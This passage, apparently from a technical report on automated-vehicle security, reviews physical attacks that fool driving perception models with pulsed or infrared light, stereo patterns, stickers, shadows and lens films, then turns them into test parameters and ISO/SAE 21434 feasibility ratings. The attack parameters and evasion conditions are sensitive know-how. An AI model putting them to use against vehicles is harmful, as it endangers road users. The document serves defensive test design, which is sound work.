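The misreading lasts only if the stripes also stay in place. If the lamp repeats its pattern 1 per cent too slowly, the stripes move by 11 rows per frame and cross the 120-row sign in about a third of a second. An earlier study, *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), addressed this with light signals that worked wherever the stripes fell. Guo and colleagues tested a similar signal outdoors in the daytime, from a car moving at about 10 km/h. Their own classifier misread the stop sign in 54.5 per cent of frames, but gave the same wrong answer in only 22.4 per cent.

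When the lamp matched the camera's frame rate and the attack tracked the car's position, the classifier misread the sign in 81.5 per cent of frames on average and gave the same wrong answer in about half. When the lamp was also synchronised with the start of each frame, the classifier reported the attacker's chosen sign in 83.2 per cent of frames. Synchronising the lamp this way needs a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable, so a requirement limited to attackers without access to the vehicle can exclude it.

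The low speed also helped the attack by giving it more time. The camera had the whole sign in view between 32 m and 10 m, a stretch that a car covers in about 8 seconds at 10 km/h but 1.6 seconds at 50 km/h. Guo and colleagues judged stability over 1.5 seconds, the period Apollo uses to decide the state of a traffic light, so an attack at normal speed would have little time to spare.

### Pulsed light against cameras that merge exposures

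High dynamic range (HDR) cameras often take several pictures with different exposure times and merge them so that both bright and dark areas are visible. This method relies on the lighting staying the same across the exposures. Domeke and colleagues used a pulsed lamp to disrupt the method.

One cited sequence has exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms. If these follow one another without gaps, a very short pulse at a random moment falls in the longest exposure 88 per cent of the time. The attacker can therefore make the exposures inconsistent without knowing when each one starts. The software that merges them may then make the final picture too dark or too bright.

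The researchers tested seven cameras indoors with a 2 W lamp 2 m away. The clearest result came from a Wyze security camera, which switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with pulsed light, as it would in poor visibility. It did not do so in ten trials with steady light or ten with light flashing at random rates. Pulsed light also made 33.7 per cent of the Wyze camera's frames at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light. But median brightness was 11.2 without the lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under pulsed light, so the typical picture under pulsed light was only about 20 per cent darker than the original dark scene.

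Some of the effect may be unrelated to merging exposures. When a camera was in single-exposure mode, 27 per cent of its frames were no more than half as bright as under steady light, although only 1 per cent were extremely dark.

The vehicle test used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device running the OpenPilot software, in a parked car with the lamp 3 m in front of it. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 per cent of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter. The display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that had appeared without the lamp. The researchers did not compare the lamp with a steady light in this test, so ordinary glare could explain the result. They also did not measure whether OpenPilot still detected the objects.

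In simulations with a 12 W lamp, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and in daylight the brightness changed by less than about 8 per cent even at the closest distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 m in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp would be in range only briefly. A lamp on a vehicle ahead could stay in range for much longer.

Domeke and colleagues defended against the attack by discarding any exposure that did not fit the others. Their software identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated cases and reduced the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. The unoptimised prototype took 109 ms per picture, more than three frame intervals at 30 frames per second, so a vehicle would need a much faster version.

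### Infrared patterns drawn by moving light

A row of lights on a spinning blade appears to people as a solid disc if it turns fast enough. Kühr and colleagues, in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used this effect with infrared lights in front of road signs. The camera records the whole pattern only if

exposure time ≥ 1 ÷ rotations per second.

An exposure of 33 ms requires at least 1,800 rotations per minute. An exposure of 1 ms would require 60,000, which is why the researchers did not test in bright daylight. This attack needs long exposures, whereas GhostStripe needs short ones, so a laboratory that tests only at noon or only at night will miss one of the two attacks.

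When the attack used a disc 30 cm across, one classifier misread a stop sign in at least 99.7 per cent of frames at distances of 5 to 20 m. A second classifier misread it in 41 to 100 per cent of frames, depending on the distance and pattern. At night, one pattern's success rate against the second classifier fell to 0.2 per cent at 15 m. The researchers attribute this to exposures shorter than a full rotation of the disc.

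They also drove a camera towards a 30 km/h sign with a 15 cm disc, at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park. Across five runs, seven classifiers misclassified between 23 and 98 per cent of frames. ResNet-50's error rate alone ranged from 28 to 64 per cent under nominally identical conditions, so a single run is a poor estimate of the average. The camera had no infrared filter, and adding one stopped the attack completely.

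The attacker can switch the lights on remotely for a single vehicle. With the lights off, the two main classifiers read almost every sign correctly even while the blade was turning. Someone who inspects the sign before or after the attack could therefore miss the cause of the error.

### Half a second of false depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each object shifts between them. This shift, called the disparity, gives the distance:

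distance = focal length in pixels × spacing between the cameras ÷ disparity in pixels.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, an object at 10 m has a disparity of 24 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. A disparity of 30 pixels would put the object at 8 m, and 18 pixels would put it at 13.3 m.

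In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used repeating patterns to exploit this ambiguity. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer. In a driving test, an attack lasting 0.5 seconds triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which the researchers projected a chessboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was.

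This result shows that a half-second attack can be enough, though a shorter one might also work. The researchers demonstrated the attack at speeds up to 40 km/h only in simulation. At that speed, a car covers 5.6 m in half a second. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared for another half second, it loses about 11 km/h, which could surprise a driver close behind even if the false reading has already disappeared. Fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error without an attacker, so the laboratory should include them for comparison.

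### From clocks to test parameters

Current audit examples do not always account for time. *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a presentation by von Twickel (2023) of Germany's BSI, includes the phantom attack as an example of a weakness in automated driving. Its trial audit tested a sign classifier on single images. Under a digital attack, the classifier identified 21.4 per cent of 2,580 images correctly, below the required 90 per cent. A single image has no duration, so such a test cannot show whether a 125 ms projection would get past a tracker.

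For pulsed light, three of the timing quantities depend on one another:

duty cycle = on-time of one pulse × repetition rate.

Pulses of 2 ms repeated 100 times per second have a duty cycle of 20 per cent. A slow meter displays the average, so a beam of 24 W/m² during each pulse would read as 4.8 W/m². An irradiance limit must therefore specify whether it applies to the peak or the average. The requirement must also distinguish the length of one pulse from that of the whole attack, since a lamp may send hundreds of pulses during a three-second approach.

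The following ranges are invented, but they show how the vehicle's clocks lead to test values.

| Parameter | Illustrative range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| On-time of one pulse | 0.1 ms to continuous | From a few image rows to a steady light |
| Length of the whole attack | 50 ms to 10 s | From two frames to a slow approach |
| Repetition rate | Single pulse to 1,000 per second | With a shortest exposure of 1 ms, much faster light looks almost steady |
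| Duty cycle | 1 to 100 per cent | Includes steady light as a comparison |
| Synchronisation | None, or matched to the frame rate within 0.1 per cent | No access to the vehicle |
| Starting point | 60 to 10 m before the sign or obstacle | The stretch in which the camera has it in view |

For an HDR camera with 0.04 ms exposures, the limits would have to cover much shorter pulses and higher repetition rates. If the attack is not synchronised with the camera, the laboratory should repeat each setting, starting the attack at random moments relative to the camera's frames, because the same 125 ms projection can fill three frames in one run and four in the next.

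Where an attack starts determines how much time the vehicle has to correct an error. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop. If a false pedestrian appears 60 m ahead, the car has 37 m, or 2.7 seconds, to check the detection before it has to brake hard. If the pedestrian appears 25 m ahead, the car has only 2 m, or about four frames. But an attacker who wants to hide a real stop sign has to start early, because a car with spatial memorization can store a sign that it has seen for one second.

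The laboratory should also keep recording after the light goes off. In the tests for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the cars displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign. At 50 km/h, a false reading made 40 m before the sign would therefore appear on the dashboard almost three seconds later.

The requirement "The vehicle shall withstand projections lasting up to 10 seconds" formally covers every shorter projection, but on its own it may lead the laboratory to test only at 10 seconds. Longer attacks are not always more dangerous. A steady lamp produces no stripes, and it did not affect the Wyze camera's low-visibility response in any of the ten trials. A phantom that lasts half a second may also disappear before other sensors and the driver can contradict it, whereas 10 seconds gives them time to do so.

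The clause should therefore list the durations and starting points to test. For example, using invented values, it could require projections lasting 100, 200 and 500 ms and 1, 2 and 5 seconds, each starting when the vehicle is 60, 40 and 25 m from the projected object. Ten passes for each of these 18 combinations would take 180 runs. The laboratory could first play recorded or simulated images to the vehicle's software to find the durations at which the result changes, then concentrate the road tests around those durations.

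## Attacks that people see but do not suspect

How long a sticker stays on a sign depends partly on whether passers-by notice anything wrong, so many researchers regard an inconspicuous attack as the more serious threat. A requirement could include human suspicion as a threat parameter, alongside area, irradiance and duration. However, researchers can measure suspicion only by asking people, whose answers depend on what they see, how long they see it and what they are asked.

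### From invisible to plainly suspicious

| Case | Road example | Who could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible to people | An infrared lamp shining a pattern onto a speed limit sign | Someone with an infrared-sensitive camera, or someone who spots the lamp |
| Visible but unnoticed | A narrow patterned strip along the edge of a sign | Someone who looks closely |
| Noticed but taken for dirt, graffiti or art | A printed patch on the road that resembles a dirty repair | Someone who knows that such a patch can mislead a car |
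| Plainly suspicious | A large, brightly coloured patch on a stop sign | Almost anyone |

The edge strip comes from *The Outline of Deception*, which leaves the number or arrow alone, assuming that attentive drivers would immediately notice a change there. Drivers may be less observant. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, Martens and Fox had people drive the same simulated route repeatedly, then changed a junction on the last drive so that the drivers no longer had priority. The drivers glanced at the new sign, but only 2 of 12 responded to it. The sample was small, and a familiar route encourages inattention, but regular commuters are also the people who pass a given sign most often. In *Change detection in traffic*, Martens showed 131 people films of six drives around a block and asked them to look for a change. Those who looked at the signs for longer were more likely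 to notice that one had changed.

The same attack can seem ordinary to one observer and suspicious to another. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a canopy with two slots, placed on private land. Sunlight passing through the slots casts bright stripes that a lane-keeping system mistakes for lane markings. A driver may take the stripes for ordinary sunlight, while a neighbour can see the odd canopy. A suspicion limit would therefore have to specify whether it concerns drivers, pedestrians or road inspectors.

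### Ratings of naturalness

Most studies show people pictures and ask whether they look natural. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces AdvCam, a method that makes adversarial patterns look like stains, snow or product labels. In an online survey, 130 participants saw one image at a time and chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic". They rated the camouflage natural 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for faint noise limited to 16/255 and 19.0 per cent for a standard adversarial patch.

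The camouflage clearly beats the patch, but its lead over the noise could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The pictures showed objects such as backpacks and mailboxes, not road signs, and the study gives no score for unaltered pictures. The noise score also does not apply to the road. When Duan and colleagues printed a noise pattern for a street scene, they had to raise the limit to 128/255, eight times the level in the survey, which made the pattern much more conspicuous.

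Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, showed 106 people computer images of a car painted with each of four adversarial camouflage patterns and asked for a naturalness score from 1 to 10. They report that 60.4 per cent of participants found the researchers' own pattern natural-looking, compared with 39.6 to 43.4 per cent for three rival patterns. These percentages match whole numbers of participants (64 out of 106 for the highest), so the researchers probably counted everyone who scored a pattern above some cut-off. The paper does not state the cut-off, and a different one could change the gap.

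A later benchmark produced a different ranking. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 physical attacks. Twenty of the papers claimed that their attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of those offered no experiment to support the claim and only 5 had asked people to judge it. The researchers then collected ratings from 126 participants for 2,688 simulated pictures of cars. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness on a five-point scale. Clean cars averaged 3.93, while MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, averaged only 2.77. In the earlier survey of 106 people, MeshAdv had trailed the pattern designed by that survey's researchers by 17 percentage points.

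Li and colleagues also found that viewing angle, distance and light affected the ratings, in some cases improving them by more than a third. Attacks looked more natural from further away and in brighter light. Some patterns benefited more than others, so a camouflage that scored worse overall could score better at 10 m. A test at only one distance could therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order.

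The benchmark includes software that predicts human ratings, which would save a laboratory from paying a panel of raters. On simulated pictures, its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On 504 real photographs, the correlation fell to 0.43, which is too low to use the software to decide whether a particular sticker is within a limit.

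Even ordinary objects can fail a naturalness test. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), 105 people with driving experience judged traffic cones inserted into street photographs. About 60 per cent accepted the adversarial cone as a valid traffic cone, and about the same share accepted the normal one. The researchers suspected that imperfect colours and shading had led people to reject the cones. A limit requiring 80 per cent approval would have classed the normal cone as suspicious.

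Ma and colleagues, whose posters made production cars display false signs, surveyed 121 people. They asked separately whether a picture contained a real stop sign and whether the picture was likely to appear in daily life, two questions that other studies merge.

| Picture | Taken for a real stop sign | Likely to appear in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine stop sign | 90% | Not reported |
| Pixel-based pattern (SIB) | 21% | 12% |
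| Earlier AI-generated image, without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| Earlier AI-generated image, with the word | 68% | 63% |
| New poster | 21% | 41% |

The image with the word "STOP" seemed the most ordinary because most people took it for a stop sign. A car that reads it as one makes the same mistake they did. The new poster is more interesting because few people mistook it for a sign. Although 59 per cent did not think it likely to appear in daily life, they would not necessarily have reported it. Some posters included pandas, and a driver may find a panda on a wall unusual without connecting it with road safety.

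### Would drivers intervene?

Asking people whether an attack looks natural does not show whether a driver would take the wheel. Three studies came closer to measuring this by asking about abnormal scenes or the need to intervene.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) uses a printed road patch whose grey and white marks make a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane. The full version measures 5.4 by 36 m. The researchers asked 100 people with driving experience to imagine that the system was steering, and showed them pictures from between 3 seconds and 1 second before the car would leave its lane. The participants did not know that the survey concerned security. Even with the most visible marks, fewer than 25 per cent would have taken over at any of these moments. With fainter marks, fewer than 15 per cent would have taken over 2.5 seconds or more before the lane departure, a share similar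 to that for a clean patch.

The study admitted only people who would not take over on the unaltered road, which excluded the most cautious drivers. The researchers also inferred that pedestrians would probably not find the patch suspicious, because the last picture showed it from about 7 m away. But the participants answered a question about driving, and a pedestrian may still find 36 m of new road surface suspicious.

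People responded very differently to a plainly suspicious attack in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023). Thirty people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and watched recordings on its driver-assistance display. When they saw a picture of a physical adversarial patch from earlier research, 80 per cent said they would take over. They were asked about abnormal scenes, which may have encouraged them to find one.

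The same participants also judged faint patches that software had inserted into the camera video. At the two least visible settings, up to 20 per cent would have taken over after studying an enlarged still image, but nobody would have after watching the video. Still images can therefore exaggerate how much a driver notices. Because these patches existed only in the video, the result does not show how visible a printed patch would be through the windscreen.

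The canopy study, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, has the most realistic design of the three. Sixty licensed drivers watched simulated journeys without knowing the study's purpose and pressed a key whenever something seemed abnormal. They missed the false lane markings in 80 per cent of trials on a clear day and 85 per cent on a wet road. In the clear-day video without an attack, they raised a false alarm in 14 per cent of trials.

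A laboratory can correct for false alarms with

share who noticed = (alerts with attack − alerts without attack) ÷ (1 − alerts without attack).

For the clear day, this is (0.20 − 0.14) ÷ 0.86, or about 7 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because the study counted alerts at any time in the clean video but only while the stripes were visible in the attack video. The correction should compare alerts over periods of equal length.

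Of the participants, 88 per cent were under 28, and the simulated car travelled at only 8 to 10 km/h with no other traffic. At normal speed, drivers would have less time to notice the stripes and more distractions. But someone who drives the road every day may notice that the markings have changed.

None of these studies asked participants whether they would report the object to the police or the road authority, although the answer matters most for how long an attack stays in place.

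### The case for a suspicion limit

An attack that nobody reports can affect more vehicles. Suppose that n vehicles pass per day, that a share q of their occupants report the object, and that the authority removes it R days after the first report. If people decide independently, the first report comes after 1/q vehicles on average, so

expected days until removal = 1 ÷ (n × q) + R

expected vehicles exposed = 1 ÷ q + n × R.

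The values in the following table are invented. The removal delay is three days. One in 10,000 vehicles leads to a report of a weathered-looking sticker, and one in 100 leads to a report of a bright patch.

| Road | Object | Days until removal | Vehicles exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, 200 vehicles a day | Weathered-looking sticker | 53 | 10,600 |
| Quiet, 200 vehicles a day | Bright patch | 3.5 | 700 |
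| Busy, 5,000 vehicles a day | Weathered-looking sticker | 5 | 25,000 |
| Busy, 5,000 vehicles a day | Bright patch | 3 | 15,100 |

On the quiet road, the inconspicuous sticker reaches 15 times as many vehicles as the bright patch. On the busy road it reaches less than twice as many, because someone soon reports either object and most of the exposure occurs while the authority arranges its removal. How suspicious an object looks therefore matters most where traffic is light or removal is quick.

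Time in place counts only while the attack works. The canopy needs bright sunlight from a suitable direction. Its designers analysed five years of solar data from five American locations and found that conditions suited a canopy 5 m above the ground in typically 2 to 4 per cent of daylight hours. Over 50 days, it would work for the equivalent of one or two days of daylight, whereas a sticker on a sign may work all day.

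The other argument is that a patch that looks like dirt does not warn the driver as a suspicious-looking one would. In tests based on recorded drives, the dirty-looking patch moved the car out of its lane in less than a second on average after it began to take effect. *Dirty Road Can Attack* assumes that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, so only a driver who distrusts the patch beforehand can prevent the departure. This argument applies only to systems with a supervising driver.

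### The case against

Attackers do not have to be subtle, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out. Someone who wants one car to miss one stop sign only needs the sticker to last for minutes. About 15,000 vehicles still pass the bright patch on the busy road before the authority removes it, and the first is in as much danger as it would be from a weathered-looking sticker. If a requirement excluded suspicious attacks, as Mobileye's definition of spoofing does, a vehicle could meet the requirement while remaining vulnerable to a pink square that any driver would ignore.

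The ratings also vary too much to set a pass mark. They changed with the viewing angle and the cut-off, and many people rejected a normal traffic cone. The surroundings probably matter, since an extra sticker attracts little attention on a signpost already covered in stickers but stands out on a new motorway sign. The benchmark of simulated cars found no significant effect of background, but it compared only two backgrounds, and participants judged the picture rather than whether the object belonged there.

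Public knowledge will also change the answers. The paper on the dirty-looking patch suggests that people ignored it because they did not know that dirt on a road could endanger an automated car. If a well-publicised accident taught them about this danger, they could quickly become suspicious of the same patch, although its effect on the vehicle would not change.

### Three ways to write the clause

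A requirement based on a human panel could read, "The vehicle shall withstand any alteration that drivers flag as abnormal at most ten percentage points more often than the clean scene." The comparison with the clean scene deals with the traffic-cone problem. But the panel would have to be large. If 14 per cent of people raise false alarms and 100 people watch each version, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that error would take 400 people per version, for every sticker, distance and type of weather.

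A limit on the expected time until removal would be closer to the concern. For example, the vehicle might have to withstand any attack expected to remain in place for more than seven days. But the result would depend as much on the road's traffic and repair service, which the manufacturer doesn't control, as on the attack. In the table above, the weathered-looking sticker lasts 53 days on the quiet road and 5 on the busy one, so the vehicle would have to withstand it only on the quiet road.

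Data on how long stickers stay on signs are also missing. Ma and colleagues state that routine inspections easily detect stickers on signs, but they give no inspection records to support this. An authority's repair log would show when someone reported a sticker, but usually not when it went up. To measure the whole period, researchers could, with the authority's consent, place harmless, dated stickers on the backs of signs or on posts and check them every day. The result would be an upper estimate, because people may tolerate stickers there that they would report on the face of a sign.

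The third option sets no suspicion limit and applies only the legibility condition from the sticker clause, which requires that nearly as many drivers read the altered sign correctly as read the clean one. The next table applies all three options to a weathered-looking sticker, an infrared pattern and a coloured patch on a stop sign. The patch is 22 cm square, about the largest sticker that the earlier area limit allows.

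| Attack | Human panel | More than seven days until removal | Legibility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weathered-looking sticker | Covered if the panel takes it for wear | Covered on the quiet road, excluded on the busy one | Covered if drivers can still read the sign |
| Infrared pattern | Covered, because the panel sees a clean sign | Covered unless someone finds the lamp or its battery runs out | Covered, because the sign looks unchanged |
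| Large coloured patch | Excluded | Excluded | Covered if drivers can still read the sign |

Every column covers the infrared pattern, however strong the lamp is. Human judgement places no limit on light that people cannot see, so the irradiance limit has to restrict the lamp's strength. The options differ most clearly on the coloured patch. Only the legibility condition requires the vehicle to read a sign that drivers can still read despite the patch, which is the safest of the three outcomes for the people in the car.

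Legibility is also easier to measure than suspicion, because a reading is either right or wrong. The panel still needs real signs, since people may rely on different features from the detector. Ma and colleagues generated images of stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to 100 people. People recognised 19 per cent of the images without the word "STOP" as stop signs, compared with 35 per cent of those without the octagonal shape. The detector still accepted 82 per cent of the images without the word. A patch over the word may therefore fail the legibility test even if it leaves the outline intact.

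The condition needs different wording for attacks that do not alter a sign. For false lane markings or a dirty-looking road patch, the panel can indicate where the lane runs. For a poster, the panel can say whether they take it for a genuine sign. With an invented threshold, the clause could read: "The vehicle shall not report a sign where at most 25 per cent of drivers see one, however unusual the object looks." This would cover the poster from the survey, at 21 per cent, but not the image with the word "STOP", at 68 per cent.

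A manufacturer can still use suspicion to estimate how many vehicles an attack would reach, and researchers have proposed adjusting risk ratings for stealth to reflect this. A manufacturer of driver assistance may also want credit for drivers who would intervene. It would have to test drivers who do not expect an attack, at normal speed, and count only those who take over early enough. The credit would be small for the dirty-looking patch, because fewer than one in five participants would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane.

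## From attack-feasibility ratings to test limits

The manufacturer has to decide how much effort by an attacker the vehicle should withstand. Cybersecurity engineers in the car industry already rate this effort with a method from the standard ISO/SAE 21434. The method produces a rating such as "medium", but a laboratory needs a measurable value, such as the brightness of a lamp, to run a test.

### How the standard rates an attack

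The standard dates from August 2021 and sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It "does not prescribe specific technology or solutions", as SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) puts it. Its central activity is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the steps, which could look like this for a stop sign:

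1. Asset: the car's correct detection of stop signs.
2. Damage scenario: the car drives into a junction without stopping. Engineers rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
3. Threat scenario: someone causes the car to miss the sign.
4. Attack path: the attacker designs a pattern, prints it and sticks it on the sign.
5. Attack feasibility rating: very low, low, medium or high, where "high" means that the attack takes little effort.
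6. Risk value: a number from 1 to 5 that combines impact and feasibility. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest of their feasibility ratings.

The standard lets the company choose a rating method, but Annex G gives three examples. The attack-potential method is the most detailed and adds up points for five kinds of effort.

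| Factor | Example points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find a weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
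| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points gives a high feasibility rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Companies may use other points and bands. In *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci gave each factor 1 to 4 points when they assessed an electric window. Their band for "high" feasibility is 0 to 5 points, so an attack must have the lowest score on all five factors to be rated high. They gave one attack on the window's control unit 13 points, which they rated as low feasibility. With the example points from Annex G, the same five levels add up to 35, which is rated as very low feasibility.

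### Three attackers, factor by factor

The following scores are illustrative. They assume an attacker who has read the published research but has to build the attack alone.

The first attacker puts printed stickers on a public sign. Designing a pattern on a public model and testing a few prints takes up to a month (4 points). The attacker must run machine-learning software but need not invent a method, so the expertise rating is "proficient" (3). A transfer attack requires no inside information about the car (0). The sign is accessible day and night, but the attacker will want to work unobserved, so the window of opportunity is "easy" rather than "unlimited" (1). A printer is standard equipment (0).

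An attacker with an infrared lamp needs about the same time (4) and expertise (3). The attacker can rarely learn from the sales brochure whether the car's camera has an infrared filter, so knowledge counts as restricted (3). The lamp and its power supply have to stay near the sign, and the lamp works only in limited ambient light, so the window of opportunity is moderate (4). Zhang and colleagues describe a similar restriction for LEDs aimed at a camera, which have to be within a few metres and in the dark. Zimmer and colleagues built their lamp for under $50, so the equipment is standard (0).

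The third attacker fires laser pulses in step with a lidar. Building a system that aims and times the pulses could take up to six months (17) and requires an expert (6). *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) points out that the attacker has to know the lidar's laser frequency and pulse timing in advance. A data sheet may contain some of this information, so knowledge is restricted (3). The attacker can work from the roadside but has to track a moving car (4). The attacker can buy photodiodes, signal generators and lasers but not a complete aiming system, so the equipment is bespoke (7).

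| Factor | Stickers | Infrared lamp | Lidar spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 8 | 14 | 37 |
| Feasibility rating | High | Medium | Very low |

The order is plausible. The distances between the totals mean much less, because an analyst could reasonably defend other scores for each attacker.

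### Scores that analysts can dispute

| Attacker | Changed assumption | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | The pattern works only if designed on the car's own, strictly confidential model | 8 → 19 | High → medium |
| Stickers | The design takes five weeks instead of a month | 8 → 21 | High → low |
| Infrared lamp | The attacker learns from a public source that the camera has no filter | 14 → 11 | Medium → high |
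| Infrared lamp | The design takes five weeks instead of a month | 14 → 27 | Medium → very low |
| Lidar spoofer | The attacker copies a working design, saving time, research and custom equipment | 37 → 18 | Very low → medium |

The jump from 4 to 17 points after one month has the largest effect. These 13 points exceed the combined widths of the medium and low bands, so one extra week can move an attack's feasibility rating from high to very low.

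The knowledge score for stickers depends on whether a transfer attack counts as the same attack. A transfer attack needs no inside knowledge but often fails. Of the 30 transferred combinations that researchers tried on four production cars, only 2 worked. The attack-potential method has no factor for the chance of success, but an analyst can partly account for it through elapsed time, since the attacker has to keep trying until a pattern works. If one pattern in 15 works and each trial takes a day, the attacker needs 15 days on average, which scores 4 points. At three days per trial, the average is 45 days and the score is 17.

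Even this calculation is too favourable to the attacker for most of the cars, because both successes involved the same car. More attempts with the same methods might never have succeeded on the others. The analyst should therefore treat a transferred pattern and a pattern designed using the car's own model as two attack paths, each with its own score and test result.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, measured the effect of the knowledge requirement in a different setting, a simulated attack on a car's internal network. The attacker falsifies the car's reported position in its lane. One version uses confidential design data and scores 21 points, which is low. The other learns the normal behaviour from recorded network traffic and scores 8, which is high. Both pushed the car about 1.25 m off course. Only 7 of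 the 13 points come from the knowledge factor itself. The other 6 come from lower scores for time and expertise, because an attacker who needs no design data also needs less of both.

The rating also depends on whether it considers the first attacker or a later imitator. Breier and Hou apply the method to attacks on the hardware of control units. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check. It scores 27 points for the first attacker, who has to find the right position and timing. For an imitator who has the published procedure, it scores 11, 15 or 21, depending on access to the unit. The same attack can thus receive any of the four ratings. In smart-card certification, evaluators rate the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such distinction.

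### Tape over a sensor

An attacker can always reach a road sign, but access to a parked car depends on whether it stands on the street, in a locked garage or in a guarded depot. This difference became relevant to perception in August 2026, when Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented "perspective-shift attacks". According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the work won the conference's best paper award. The attacker covers a camera or lidar with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle, so the sensor produces a clear picture of a different part of the surroundings.

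The researchers tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on an automated research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees considerably impaired camera-based lane detection and lidar-based position tracking, and could make the vehicle cross into the oncoming lane. The object detectors' confidence scores stayed almost as high as before, although the detectors placed objects in the wrong position. A monitor that checks only for falling confidence scores would therefore probably miss the attack.

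A 20° shift causes a serious position error. With the example camera, whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, an object straight ahead moves by 2,000 × tan 20° ≈ 728 pixels, three quarters of the way from the centre to the edge of the picture. At 50 m, this is a sideways error of 18 m. Even a 1° shift would produce an error of 87 cm at that distance, and it might be harder for the vehicle to detect. A laboratory should therefore test small angles as well as the largest one the requirement covers.

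Illustrative scores for the film are 1 point for time, 3 for expertise, 0 for knowledge and, if the film counts as standard equipment, 0 for equipment. The total is then 4 points plus the score for window of opportunity.

| Access to the car | Window score | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker keeps the car at home | 0 | 4 | High |
| Parked on the street overnight | 1 | 5 | High |
| In a workshop for a few hours | 4 | 8 | High |
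| In a guarded depot with daily sensor checks | 10 | 14 | Medium |

Breier and Hou rate the window of opportunity as difficult for any unauthorised person who has the victim's car for minutes to hours, because such a person can rarely remove and refit a control unit unnoticed. This reasoning does not apply to a sensor on the outside of the car. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attack requires physical contact, but the attacker can reach the sensors from outside and few owners check them for tape. Other attacks on the camera, such as scratching the lens, leave nothing to peel off. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies physical imperfections of this kind.

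Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently, and Kamtam and colleagues, who found that this factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones.

The five factors also omit how many vehicles an attack reaches. A sticker on a sign can affect every passing car with the same model, but only at that spot, while a film affects one car wherever it goes. A manufacturer with a large fleet may care more about the sticker, even though the film puts that one car's passenger in danger at every bend.

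### When the rating method decides the result

The other two methods in Annex G are simpler. One uses only the attack vector, meaning where the attacker has to be: an attack over a network rates high, from an adjacent network medium, through local access low and through physical access very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for rating weaknesses in computer systems:

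exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction.

The vector weight for physical access is 0.20, and the remaining three weights multiply to at most 0.556, so the result never exceeds 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 ≈ 0.91. In the standard's example, any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. As Breier and Hou point out, both methods rate every physical attack as very low, however easy it is.

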